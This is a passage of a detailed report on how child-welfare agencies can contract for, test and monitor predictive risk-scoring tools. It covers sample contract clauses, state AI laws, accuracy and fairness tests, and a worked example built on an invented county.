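ACF has stronger evidence when it says that trials and other studies show a "potential" to improve safety and reduce disparities. The Grimon and Mills trial supports that wording. However, the brief's key points describe the models as "successfully implemented" over the past decade and do not mention the agencies that dropped them.

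A United Nations report from February 2025 argued that tools for finding and investigating families can burden poor and minority households the most. It said that more than 75 percent of children whom U.S. agencies remove enter foster care because of neglect allegations, which often reflect unstable housing, a lack of food or limited medical care. Even a model that predicts removals accurately will repeat that pattern. Supporters reply that agencies can use a score to direct help to these families before a crisis. Both sides can cite the Northampton trial, in which the scores increased both services and placements.

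Federal money may produce better evidence. According to the technology vendor CAI, ACF planned to award $6 million in grants of $400,000 to $600,000 each, enough for 10 to 15 projects. CAI says recipients must engage the community and evaluate outcomes. Illinois and New Hampshire had no such requirement when they bought Rapid Safety Feedback.

Without waiting for those results, Idaho's Department of Health and Welfare planned to pilot a risk-scoring system in January 2026 and launch it statewide in March. One part of the system gives workers risk scores when a report comes in, and another shows supervisors scores and case histories. A third maps family relationships, which could prevent the missing links between relatives that undermined the scores in Illinois.

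Lance McCleve, an official at the department, told StateScoop that the model would prompt workers to pause when a case "has a really high likelihood of maltreatment in the near future." McCleve hoped it would steer families toward prevention services rather than foster care. StateScoop did not name the model's supplier or give any accuracy figures. Two months would be too short to learn whether children were safer, since the models in Los Angeles and Colorado predict outcomes over two years.

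## What should an agency's contract require?

An agency that adopts a risk model before anyone has measured its results will depend on its contract to find out later whether the model works. Government AI contracts contain few terms that would help. In *How State Governments Should Purchase AI*, Kim and Kesari (2026) sorted 3,771 provisions from 215 contracts in California, Florida and Utah. They classed 77 percent as standard boilerplate, 5.3 percent as transparency terms, such as audit rights, and 2.4 percent as terms on fairness and accountability. A contract needs only one good audit clause, so these percentages don't show how many of the 215 contracts had one.

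Nash attached three standards to the 2017 memo on AURA and wanted Los Angeles County to address them before it used any predictive model. To define the model's purpose, the county should settle what the model predicts, for whom, and how staff will use the result, and should involve the community throughout. To be transparent, it should explain what information drives the scores and how racism may have shaped that information. To monitor the model, it should get independent evaluations and track the balance between false positives and false negatives.

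The standards cover much of what went wrong with the abandoned tools, but they include no numerical requirements, no penalty for failure, and no rule about who keeps the risk scores when a contract ends. A contract can add all three. The sample clauses below are invented, and an agency's lawyers would have to adapt them to state law.

### Before the agency signs

Illinois caseworkers saw similarity scores labeled as probabilities of death, and New Hampshire's contract later described the same tool in much the same way. A purpose clause should define the score in words that staff can compare with their screens:

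> The score estimates the chance that a child will enter foster care within 24 months, not the chance of death or injury. Staff may use it only to choose investigations for a second review and may not cite it as a reason to remove a child.

Because the vendor doesn't control what caseworkers do, the contract can make it responsible for the definition and the wording on the screen, and make the agency responsible for training and use. After the Illinois program failed, Eckerd said it had recommended trained reviewers. A written division of duties would have shown what each side had agreed to do.

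The agency should then test the model on its own closed cases. Los Angeles County learned about AURA's false alarms this way, before the tool scored any live cases.

> Before the agency pays for a license or shows staff any score, the vendor will score two years of closed cases, using only what the records contained on the day of each referral. The agency will withhold the outcomes until it has the scores.

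Withholding the outcomes stops the vendor from fitting the model to them. The vendor still needs some outcomes to build a model, so the agency can supply older cases with their outcomes and newer ones without. The vendor may also be unwilling to do this work without a guaranteed sale, so the agency can pay a fixed fee for the test whatever the result.

The clause should also cover free pilots. *Procuring Public-Sector AI* (Eslami, Heidari and colleagues, 2025), which drew on interviews with 19 city employees, found that local governments often lacked clear accountability for purchases too cheap to trigger the usual review. A pilot paid for by a foundation can escape scrutiny in the same way.

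### What the agency and outsiders can see

Nobody at Los Angeles County could see how AURA weighted its inputs, and agencies outside child welfare have had the same trouble. Kim and Kesari report that Arkansas could not explain the details of a model it used to determine Medicaid benefits. An Idaho agency refused to disclose its formula for allocating benefits, saying it was a vendor's trade secret.

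> The vendor will list every input, its source and its weight, and will describe the cases it used to build the model. If the model has no fixed weights, the vendor will provide a way to see which inputs raised or lowered each score.

Vendors will claim trade secrecy, and they have a better case for the code than for the list of inputs. The agency could publish the inputs, as Allegheny County did, and inspect the weights and code under a confidentiality agreement. The California Department of Technology's *GenAI Special Provisions* (2025) let the state audit a vendor's training data at any time with reasonable notice. Those provisions apply only to generative AI, such as chatbots, but a county could borrow the approach. The Virginia Office of Data Governance and Analytics' *AI Vendor Assessment Plan* has a useful checklist for training data that includes the sources, the cutoff date and the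 demographic makeup.

Owning the scores is not enough, as Maine found when it lost access to Eckerd's portal.

> The agency owns every score. Each month, the vendor will deliver a file with each score, the inputs and model version that produced it, and a log of which staff saw it and when.

A vendor may worry that someone could reconstruct its model from a file of thousands of scores and inputs. The agency can promise not to rebuild the model or give the file to a competitor, but it should keep the file. Without a record of what staff saw, it can't work out later how a faulty score affected a family.

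The contract should also settle whether the vendor may use families' records for its own purposes. New Hampshire let Eckerd use them to improve Eckerd's product. GSA, which manages much federal purchasing, has drafted *Proposed Government AI System Terms and Conditions*, which would forbid vendors to use government data to improve AI for other customers. The Coalition for Government Procurement (2026), which represents contractors, objected that the proposed AI clause as a whole was too broad and that burdensome requirements could drive companies out of the government market. A county could let the vendor use its records to improve the county's own model, but require separate written consent before the vendor uses them for anything it sells elsewhere.

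SAS and Eckerd both reported on the success of their own tools, so the agency also needs the right to bring in someone else:

> The agency may choose an outside evaluator to test the model and publish the results. The vendor may take 30 days to check the draft for trade secrets, but may not veto the findings.

The contract can reassure the vendor by excluding evaluators who work for its competitors. The agency has to protect the children in the files, so it can remove the names from the files and have researchers work on its own computers.

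Allegheny County requested proposals from evaluators at the end of 2015, months before its tool went live. According to its Department of Human Services, the county chose Stanford University to study the tool's impact and the firm Hornby Zeller Associates to study how staff used it. The county also commissioned an ethics review before launch, but that review was less independent because both reviewers, Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill, belonged to the consortium that won the contract to build the tool.

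Evaluations do the public little good if the agency can't release them, and Illinois released none when Morisy asked.

> This contract, the list of inputs and all test results are public records. The vendor will mark any trade secrets when it delivers a document, and will pay its own legal costs if it goes to court to stop a release.

Vendors may fear that the public will misread an error rate, as happened with AURA's "95 percent", so the agency can let them attach an explanation to the results. No contract can override the laws that keep children's records confidential, so the agency would publish totals rather than individual scores.

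### Changes, renewal and leaving

The agencies Teixeira and Boyas interviewed generally recognized that a model needs fresh data at least once a year. The model an agency tests before buying may therefore differ from the one its staff use two years later.

> The vendor will give 30 days' notice before it changes the inputs, weights, cut-off or display, and will score the same test cases with the old and new versions. It will report any fault within two working days.

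Thirty days is too long to wait for an urgent repair, so the contract can allow immediate fixes if the vendor reports them the next day and keeps the old version. The agency should also have to report changes to its own database, because a model can produce errors when the records it uses change. Allegheny's wrong scores came from faulty database queries.

Long contracts make it harder to act on bad results. Kim and Kesari found that state AI contracts in a national collection averaged seven years. In Michigan, an automated system wrongly accused tens of thousands of unemployed people of fraud between 2013 and 2015. The state replaced it in 2022 under a ten-year contract with another company, and Kim and Kesari found that neither contract meaningfully required independent performance audits. They recommend shorter terms and a rule of "no test, no renewal." New Hampshire, by contrast, extended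 its contract with Eckerd based on a correlation it never quantified.

> The first term is one year. The agency may renew only if an independent test shows that the model flags at least 40 percent of the children who later enter foster care, while flagging no more than 10 percent of all cases.

The agency would take the actual percentages from its test before purchase. A vendor should refuse a contract that depends on a fall in child deaths, because in most places deaths are too few to separate the tool's effect from chance. Renewal can depend on how well the model ranks cases, while the agency studies separately whether children are safer. One year is too short to check a 24-month prediction, so the first renewal could use outcomes within six months, and later renewals could use outcomes over the full 24 months.

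Open Contracting Partnership's *Best practices in AI procurement* (2026), a guide from a nonprofit that works on public purchasing, lists costly exit terms and vendor ownership of data as red flags. An exit clause might read:

> When the contract ends for any reason, the vendor will deliver all scores, logs and documentation within 30 days. It will help the agency switch systems for up to 90 days at the rates listed here, and will delete its copies once the agency confirms that the files open.

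The vendor would likely object to working for free for a customer it has lost, so the contract pays it at the listed rates. Listing the rates also stops the vendor from charging whatever it wants once the agency has decided to leave.

A small county probably won't win all of these terms. Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* warns that unrealistic demands for transparency and accuracy can prolong negotiations or make them fail. It adds that agencies have more chance to write their own requirements when they buy a customized product than when they buy off the shelf. Many governments also join a contract that another state has already negotiated, as they did for more than four-fifths of the contracts in the national collection.

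If a county can't get everything it asks for, it should insist on the test on past cases, the monthly file of scores and a short first term. These let it measure the tool's errors and leave if they are too high, even if it never sees the code.

### Building a model instead

None of the agencies that Teixeira and Boyas interviewed had enough staff to build a model alone, and many said they couldn't pay competitive salaries for people with the right skills. All had spent several years planning. Going from a request for proposals to a working model in less than a year was probably unrealistic, whoever built it.

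An in-house model would need at least a statistician and a database engineer for as long as the agency used it. Assuming each cost $150,000 a year with benefits, the agency would spend $300,000 a year, nearly three times what New Hampshire paid Eckerd. That is hard to justify in a small state but reasonable for a system as large as Los Angeles County's. If those few employees left, the agency might have nobody who understood the model.

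Building the model in-house is the better choice for a large agency that has reliable, linked records and expects to revise the model often. Owning the code doesn't make up for bad records, as Oregon found with its model for returning foster children home.

A university team suits an agency that has good records but can't hire its own specialists, and academics have more reason than a company to publish the design. Allegheny County asked for proposals in 2014 and launched its tool in August 2016, using a data system that already linked records from several services. Foundations paid part of the cost, including Casey Family Programs, which also funded pilots of Rapid Safety Feedback. Foundation money doesn't have to weaken procurement, since Allegheny requested proposals, hired separate evaluators and published its list of variables.

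A university can become as hard to replace as a company, and the developers of Allegheny County's model still work with the county. A contract with a university needs the same clauses on audits, logs and ending the contract as one with a company.

Agencies that preferred companies valued the companies' experience in other industries and their polished products, which fit more easily into daily work. A buyer still needs at least one employee who can run the test before purchase and analyze the monthly files. Two agencies in the Teixeira and Boyas study had a contractor build the first version while they trained or hired people to take over.

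### Legal duties in 2026

No federal law sets an accuracy standard for child-welfare risk models, but federal funding rules affect who can own one. Under a 2016 federal rule, states that build a Comprehensive Child Welfare Information System, a case database that the federal government helps pay for, must keep a data quality plan and review their data quality every two years.

Under related rules, when federal money helps pay for developing software, the contract must give the state or local government ownership of that software. Ready-made commercial products are exempt, but federal money can't pay for proprietary applications developed specifically for these programs. An agency that wants federal money for a custom model therefore has a strong reason to refuse a secret formula. The rules don't cover a model that a foundation or the state pays for without federal money.

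Disability law applies regardless of who provides the funding. The Americans with Disabilities Act covers state and local governments, and Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act covers any agency that takes federal money. A 2024 rule from the federal health department details how Section 504 applies to child welfare. It prohibits decisions based on stereotypes or speculation that a parent can't safely care for a child because of a disability. Several states have sued over the rule, but both statutes apply even without it.

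Neither statute bans risk models, but an agency will struggle to show that it complies if it doesn't know whether its model factors in psychiatric treatment or disability benefits. In 2023 the Associated Press reported that the U.S. Justice Department was examining whether Allegheny's tool discriminated against families with disabilities.

State laws on government AI often bind only state agencies. According to WashU Law's *Government Use of AI*, Connecticut forbids its agencies to use AI that causes unlawful discrimination, and California requires its agencies to assess risks before deployment. Connecticut's law covers child protection because a state agency runs it there. Counties run it in California, so the state agencies' duties don't bind Los Angeles County. Florida, where Eckerd developed its tool, passed no comprehensive law on government AI in its 2026 session, according to FSU College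 of Law's *Government Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

Texas's *S.B. No. 1964*, in force since September 2025, covers AI meant to make, or able to change, a decision about someone's access to a government service. State agencies and local governments must both adopt minimum standards written by the state's technology department. The standards must require them to assess a system's performance before launch and again after any material change to the system, its data or its use. If a vendor breaks the law and doesn't fix the problem after two notices, each allowing 30 days, a state agency may void the contract.

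The Texas law probably does not cover a hotline score, because an investigation is not obviously a government service and the law exempts systems that do "a preparatory task to an assessment". The law also makes impact assessments confidential, so a Texas agency that wants to publish its error rates should have the vendor put them in a separate report.

New York State's LOADinG Act originally required state agencies to have human review and impact assessments for certain automated decisions, but a February 2025 amendment deleted both requirements, according to the newsletter Byte Back. The governor signed another law in December 2025. According to the legislative database BillTrack50, it requires agencies to publish impact assessments and stop using any tool found to discriminate.

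An amendment signed on February 13, 2026 repealed those requirements before they could take effect. Under the enacted version, New York State Senate's *S. 8831*, counties need to list only the automated tools they use for employment decisions. Counties run child protection in most of the state, so a county could use a model to score every family reported to it without listing the model under this law.

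In November 2025, New York City's council unanimously passed the GUARD Act, a set of bills to create an office that would assess city agencies' AI tools and write rules for buying them, according to City & State New York (2025). The New York City Council (2025) says the office would also investigate public complaints and publish a list of the systems it had assessed before deployment. It is unclear when the office's duties begin. Its oversight would cover the city's child-welfare agency, which already has to report its algorithmic tools every year.

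### Templates and federal purchasing rules

Some widely cited documents impose no duties on a county. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, a White House budget office memo, governs purchases by federal agencies. The GSA terms are also for federal contracts and were still a draft in August 2026, according to EPIC's (2026) account of its comments on them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary, though Texas has made it partly binding by requiring its state standards to be consistent with it.

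The most practical free templates for a county come from the GovAI Coalition, a network of government staff that the City of San José launched in 2023. By mid-2026 it had more than 3,000 members in 900 agencies, according to Kim and Kesari. The coalition's *A Guide to Our Deliverables* (2024) describes a vendor agreement with ten provisions, including ones on performance, bias, human oversight and auditing. The agreement is optional unless a county's own rules require it, but its terms bind the vendor once the county attaches them to a contract.

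Vendors also fill in the GovAI Coalition's *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems*, a form on the system's purpose, intended use and training data. The coalition may make the completed form public. Because the coalition's templates cover everything from translation software to traffic prediction, a child-protection agency would still have to add its own target outcome, limits on use and minimum accuracy.

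## How can an agency test a tool's errors?

An agency can measure a tool's errors without seeing the code if it can compare the tool's scores with later outcomes. But the agencies that Teixeira and Boyas interviewed in 2017 all declined to comment on their tools' accuracy because they thought it was too early to tell. A 2025 White House memo requires federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before deploying it, according to the law firm Covington's *OMB Issues First Trump 2.0-Era Requirements* (2025), but the memo does not bind states or counties. A county can get the scores through audit rights in its contract, but it still has to design the test.

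### Scoring a period the model has not seen

The agency should first freeze the model's version, inputs and handling of missing records until the test is over. If the code is secret, the agency can send the vendor the same 100 old referrals every month. If any of the scores change, the model has changed.

The agency should then use the frozen model to score referrals made after the period used to build it. Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues tested the current Los Angeles model on a random quarter of the investigated referrals from 2016 and 2017, the same two years they used to build it. That test can detect a model that fits only the cases used to build it, but not one that has gone out of date.

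In late 2014, Pennsylvania changed its definitions of maltreatment and of who must report it, which may have made one of Allegheny County's models less accurate. That model, which predicts new referrals, had an AUC of 0.73 on its whole test sample but only 0.68 on referrals from early 2014, whose two-year outcomes fell mostly after the change. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services reported no similar drop for the model that predicts foster care.

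Limiting the test to the records as they stood on the day of each referral takes some care. Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues (2019), who built a hotline tool for a Colorado county, warn in *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* that staff may not add some of the adults in a household to the file until an investigation is under way. A model tested on the completed file would use information that nobody had at the hotline, so it would seem more accurate than it is.

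The agency also has to decide what counts as one event. In the Colorado data, 957 scored referrals came before a severe or fatal incident, but they involved only 432 children. If the agency counts every referral, one child with many referrals can look like several successes. The developers ignored incidents within 60 days of a referral, because the referral might have been about the incident itself. But this also leaves out children hurt soon after a call, whom a hotline most needs to find.

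### One invented county

Suppose a county gets 20,000 referrals a year, each about a different child, and 100 of them precede a death or severe injury within six months. Its supervisors can review five files a day, or 1,825 a year. The county should set the tool's cut-off so that it flags about as many referrals as they can review. Los Angeles County flags the top 10 percent of investigations partly because its supervisors can handle about that many.

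The invented county ranks its referrals by score, flags the top 1,825 and looks up what happened. If the tool's sensitivity is 60 percent, the table looks like this.

| | Severe event | No severe event recorded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 1,765 | 1,825 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 18,135 | 18,175 |
| Total | 100 | 19,900 | 20,000 |

The precision is 3.3 percent, so supervisors would review about 30 files for each severe event they found. If they reviewed 1,825 files chosen at random instead, they would find only about nine of the 100 events. The tool finds more than six times as many in the same number of files.

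The 60 percent is only an estimate, because another year would bring different children and a somewhat different count. Statisticians often calculate the likely range with a formula called the Wilson interval. If *p* is the observed share, *n* is the number of events and *z* is 1.96 (for 95 percent confidence), then:

range = [*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

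If a tool flags 60 of 100 events, the range for its sensitivity is about 50 to 69 percent. The other 19,900 referrals don't narrow the range, because sensitivity depends only on the children who were hurt. A county a tenth the size, whose tool flagged six of 10 events, would get a range of 31 to 83 percent. Four years of data from the larger county would narrow its range to 55 to 65 percent.

Collins, Ogundimu and Altman recommend testing medical prediction models on data with at least 100 events, and ideally 200 or more (*Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, 2015). Few counties have that many deaths and severe injuries. Even Allegheny County found only 21 children in nearly five years who were killed or critically injured more than 50 days after a referral. Small counties therefore need to use many years of data, test against a more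 common outcome, or pool their data with other counties. Pooled results can look good on average even if the tool fails in one county because of how its staff keep records.

If the tool states probabilities, the county should check its calibration by grouping referrals with similar scores.

| Referrals, ranked by score | Average stated risk | Events predicted | Events observed |
|---|---|---|---|
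| Top 365 | 9% | 33 | 35 |
| Next 1,460 | 1.8% | 26 | 25 |
| Other 18,175 | 0.2% | 36 | 40 |

These differences are small enough to be due to chance. Percentages like those in Illinois would have failed this test immediately, because a 90 percent risk for the top 365 children would mean about 330 events in that group alone.

### Comparing the tool with current practice

A tool can beat random choice and still be no better than the county's existing questionnaire or its staff. But Hall and co-authors report that people's child-welfare decisions also remain unreliable and inconsistent despite decades of efforts to improve them. The county should therefore ask whether the tool makes fewer mistakes than its current methods when each is allowed the same number of reviews.

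Suppose the county's questionnaire would have flagged 40 of the 100 severe events, including 30 that the tool also flagged. The tool then caught 30 events that the questionnaire missed, and the questionnaire caught 10 that the tool missed. If the two were equally good, chance would produce a split at least this uneven less than once in 400 tries. This is much clearer evidence of a difference than the two separate ranges, which nearly touch. The county can get it only by testing both methods on the same referrals.

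Allegheny County compared its model with Structured Decision Making (SDM) using California's figures for SDM. Children in the county model's highest-risk group were 23 times as likely to enter foster care as those in its lowest-risk group, compared with nine times for SDM. The California figures covered a shorter period than the county's, so some of the difference may have come from the places and periods rather than the tools.

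The county's other comparison was fairer. It compared the model with a simple rule that flagged any referral involving someone with at least two referrals in the past year. The rule flagged 21 percent of referrals, and 15 percent of those led to foster care within two years. When the model flagged the same number, 27 percent did. An agency should always include a rule like this in its tests, because it costs almost nothing and anyone can understand it.

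In Douglas County, the developers compared scores with workers' past decisions. Workers had investigated 46 percent of the children with the lowest score, and 0.3 percent of those entered foster care within two years. Workers had not investigated more than 40 percent of the children with the highest score, and 27 percent of those were later referred again and placed in foster care.

This suggests the scores could have helped, but it doesn't prove the workers were wrong. The scores did not reflect what the caller had alleged, and an investigation can be worthwhile even if nobody removes the child. About nine of the 15 months the developers examined also overlapped with the period they used to build the model.

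### Race, disability and type of allegation

The county should repeat the tests for each racial group, for families with and without a disabled parent or child, and for each type of allegation. It should do this even if the model leaves out race and disability. To identify disabilities, the county may need to link medical or benefit records, because a blank field in a child-welfare file doesn't mean that nobody in the family is disabled.

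Whether a tool looks fair can depend on which outcome the county checks. In the Colorado data, Black children entered foster care at about the same rate as other children with the same score, so the tool looked fair by that measure. Vaithianathan and colleagues then checked deaths and near-deaths. Children who had scored 17 or higher out of 20 were 3.9 times as likely as the rest to later die or nearly die. The figure was 5.6 for Hispanic children but only 1.4 for Black children, with a range of 0.5 to 3.9. The tool might therefore identify Black children in danger almost as well as it identifies children in general, or it might not identify them at all. The developers advised telling hotline workers that the link between score and severe harm varied by race.

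The invented county would have the same problem. If 25 of its 100 severe events involved Black children and the tool flagged 15 of them, the range for the share flagged would be 41 to 77 percent. With one year of data, the county would more often than not miss a real gap of 20 percentage points between Black children and others. It could compare false positive rates much more precisely, because it would have thousands of children in each group with no recorded event.

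Separate tables for each type of allegation can reveal other kinds of cases that a tool misses. The Colorado tool tested in *Better Together?* relied mainly on a family's history and did not use the current allegation. A child with no history could get a low score even if the caller clearly described sexual abuse, which state law required the agency to investigate. The tool could miss many such cases and still have good overall results.

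### A silent run, then monthly checks

A model that did well on past records can still fail on live ones. *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules*, a review of medical research, describes testing on new cases as ideal but accepts the use of existing data. A county can use both by having the tool score live referrals for six months while hiding the scores from staff, then recalculating the scores for those referrals from the same source of records it used for the earlier test. If the two sets of scores differ, either the earlier test used information that was not available when the referrals arrived or the live system is losing data.

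Douglas County's system linked people to their past records only if their name, Social Security number and date of birth all matched, so a single blank field, such as a missing birth date, could remove a parent's history from the score. Before the Los Angeles launch, the developers checked for such faults on the county's own server by comparing the model's inputs with the original records for 32 random referrals, which involved 152 people. They corrected the inconsistencies they found.

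The invented county would have only about 50 severe events in six months, too few to measure sensitivity again. The silent run is mainly for finding faults and counting how many flags staff would get each day. During the run, the tool may correctly flag a child whom nobody then checks, so the county should keep the run short. But it can't know which flags to trust until it has confirmed that the live scores are right.

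Faults can also appear after launch, as they did in Allegheny County. The Douglas County developers track a 100-day average for each of their model's 460 inputs. The system sends an alert if an average stays more than three standard deviations from its original level for 30 days in a row. The developers rejected a stricter limit because it produced too many false alerts.

A fault therefore has to last at least a month before this system reports it, and some faults would never show up. For example, if half the people were men and someone accidentally swapped the codes for men and women, the averages would hardly move, but the scores could be badly wrong. Checking files by hand can catch such errors. If a fault affects a tenth of all files, a worker who checks 30 random files a month has about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one affected file.

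### Deciding in advance when to stop

An English research center, What Works for Children's Social Care, set a pass mark before it saw any results. It built 24 models to predict whether children's cases in four local authorities would become more serious. To pass, a model needed an "average precision" of more than 0.65. This measure averages a model's precision over many cut-offs. A random ranking scores about the same as the share of cases that became more serious, which was between 2 and 17 percent.

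*Machine learning in children's services* (Clayton, Sanders and colleagues, 2021) reports that none of the models passed. Ten had an AUC above 0.65, but the researchers called that an "easy win" because it mostly reflected the many children who were not at risk. Community Care's *'No evidence' machine learning works well in children's social care, study finds* reports that, on average, the models missed four out of five children at risk and six in ten of their flags were wrong. Because the researchers had chosen their measure in advance, they could not switch to the more flattering AUC.

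Other agencies should copy the method but set their own minimum instead of using 0.65. Severe events are so rare that the invented county's tool would fall far short of 0.65, yet it would still be useful for choosing files to review. That county might do better to reject the tool if it flags fewer than 50 of the 100 events. It would then have about a 2 percent chance of wrongly rejecting a tool whose true sensitivity is 60 percent, and about a 3 percent chance of wrongly accepting one whose true sensitivity is 40 percent. If a county with 10 events required the tool to flag at least five, those chances would be 17 and 37 percent.

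The table gives a possible set of rules for the invented county.

| Stage | Result | What the county does |
|---|---|---|
| Test on past referrals | The tool flags fewer than 50 of 100 events, or no more than the questionnaire does | Rejects the tool |
| Tests by group | The tool clearly misses more events in one group than in the others | Delays the launch until a corrected model passes a new test |
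| Silent run | More than 2 percent of live scores differ from the recalculated ones | Delays the launch and finds the cause |
| Monthly checks | An input fails or changes without explanation | Hides the scores and rechecks the affected families |
| Yearly review | Removals rise because of the tool, but injuries do not fall | Ends its use |

The county should also name the official who must act on each result. Otherwise a bad result can sit in a file while staff keep using the scores.

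### What past records cannot settle

Past records show what happened after the agency's decisions, not what would have happened if it had decided differently. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) uses 83,311 Allegheny referrals to study this problem. The data included later foster-care placements only for calls that workers had screened in. A test on those calls can't show how well a model would do on families that workers chose not to investigate.

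Harm in those families may also go unrecorded, though hospital records can reveal some of it. Allegheny County found that children with the highest score were 17 times as likely as those with the lowest to have gone to the local children's hospital after an assault, but only 1.4 times as likely to have gone after an accidental fall. This is the expected pattern if the scores reflect danger at home. But the hospital data began in 2002 and the referrals in 2010, so some of the injuries happened before the scores that were meant to predict them. The data also omit injured children whom nobody took to the hospital.

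Successful help also makes a correct warning look false. Suppose that 80 of the invented county's flagged children would have been hurt if the agency had done nothing, but ordinary casework protected 20 of them. The records show 60 events, so the other 20 children look like false alarms. The tool's sensitivity is 60 percent based on those records, but 67 percent (80 out of 120) when measured against what would have happened without help. If caseworkers had protected all 80, every flag would look like a false alarm. When the tool predicts foster care placement, the records can instead make it look more accurate than it is, because an investigation prompted by a flag makes removal more likely.

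Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, propose estimating what would have happened to each family without an investigation. They use a technique called doubly robust estimation, which in its usual form is:

estimated outcome = *m* + (1 − *T*) ÷ (1 − *q*) × (*Y* − *m*)

Here *m* is the predicted chance of harm without an investigation, and *q* is the chance that workers would investigate a family like this one. *T* is 1 if they investigated and 0 if not, and *Y* is 1 if harm followed and 0 if not. If workers investigate 80 percent of families of a certain kind, the correction for each one they did not investigate counts five times (1 ÷ 0.2), because that family also represents four that they did. Averaging the results over all flagged families gives the precision the tool would have had if nobody had investigated. The method still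 works if either *m* or *q* is wrong, but not if both are.

The method also depends on the records containing everything that influenced both the workers' decision and the outcome. Coston and colleagues think this may be reasonable for hotline decisions but acknowledge that nobody can test it. For example, a worker may hear panic in a caller's voice that the database doesn't record. The method can't cover allegations that the law always requires an agency to investigate, because there are no similar uninvestigated families to learn from.

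### What a randomized rollout can add

A county can avoid some of these problems by scoring every family but showing staff only a randomly chosen half of the scores. If fewer children are hurt in the group with visible scores, showing the scores probably protected children. Children saved by a warning count in the tool's favor in this test, but would count as errors in a test on past records.

Such a trial doesn't show what would have happened to investigated families without an investigation. To find out, the county would have to decide at random whether to investigate some families, which would be indefensible when a child might be in serious danger. A trial doesn't uncover hidden harm either, so it needs records from outside the agency. *Better Together?* used statewide hospital records in case families moved. It left out the first 30 days after each referral because an investigation can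 itself lead to a doctor's visit.

The unit of randomization matters too. In that trial, each household stayed in the same group if someone reported it again. In Douglas County, chance decided which teams saw scores each day, so a family referred twice could end up in both groups. This made it harder to measure what happened to children later.

Severe events are usually too rare to be the outcome measured in a single-county trial. If showing the scores prevented a fifth of these events, the hypothetical county would need to run its trial for about seven years to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. It should measure a more common outcome, such as hospital admissions for injuries, or run the trial jointly with other counties.

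If hiding scores from some staff is impractical, a county can have its offices start using the tool at different times, in random order, and compare the offices that have started with those still waiting. A new law or a pandemic would affect both groups, so it would be less likely to distort the result. But with as few offices as the Los Angeles pilot had, local differences could still distort it.

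### How many false flags are acceptable?

The answer depends on what staff do with a flag. If *p* is the tool's precision, *B* is the benefit of acting on a correct flag and *C* is the cost of acting on a wrong one, then flagging does more good than harm if:

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

At the invented county's precision of 3.3 percent, the benefit of a correct flag has to be more than 29 times the harm of a false one. Any estimate of that benefit has to account for how often the response works, since finding a child in danger does not guarantee that anyone can protect them.

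A wrong flag may do a family little harm if it brings an offer of voluntary help that the family can refuse without consequences. If it brings closer supervision of an investigation already under way, as in Los Angeles, it mostly burdens the agency. At two hours per file, 1,825 reviews would require about two full-time workers. That could be worthwhile if the reviews prevented even a few of the 60 severe events.

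If every flag brought a new investigation, caseworkers would question 1,765 families whose children had no severe event that year. Allegheny County's developers noted that an investigation can help a family get useful services, but they also warned that a false alarm could disrupt a child's home and stigmatize the family. A precision of 3.3 percent is too low to justify investigating a family without other evidence of danger.

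The way an agency uses a flag can also change over time. Some agencies told Teixeira and Boyas that when there aren't enough services to offer, risk scores could make workers more cautious and increase the number of children in foster care. A county that adopts a tool only for file reviews should therefore count how many of those reviews lead to new investigations or removals. If that number rises, wrong flags are likely to do more harm, and the county should reconsider whether 3.3 percent is good enough.
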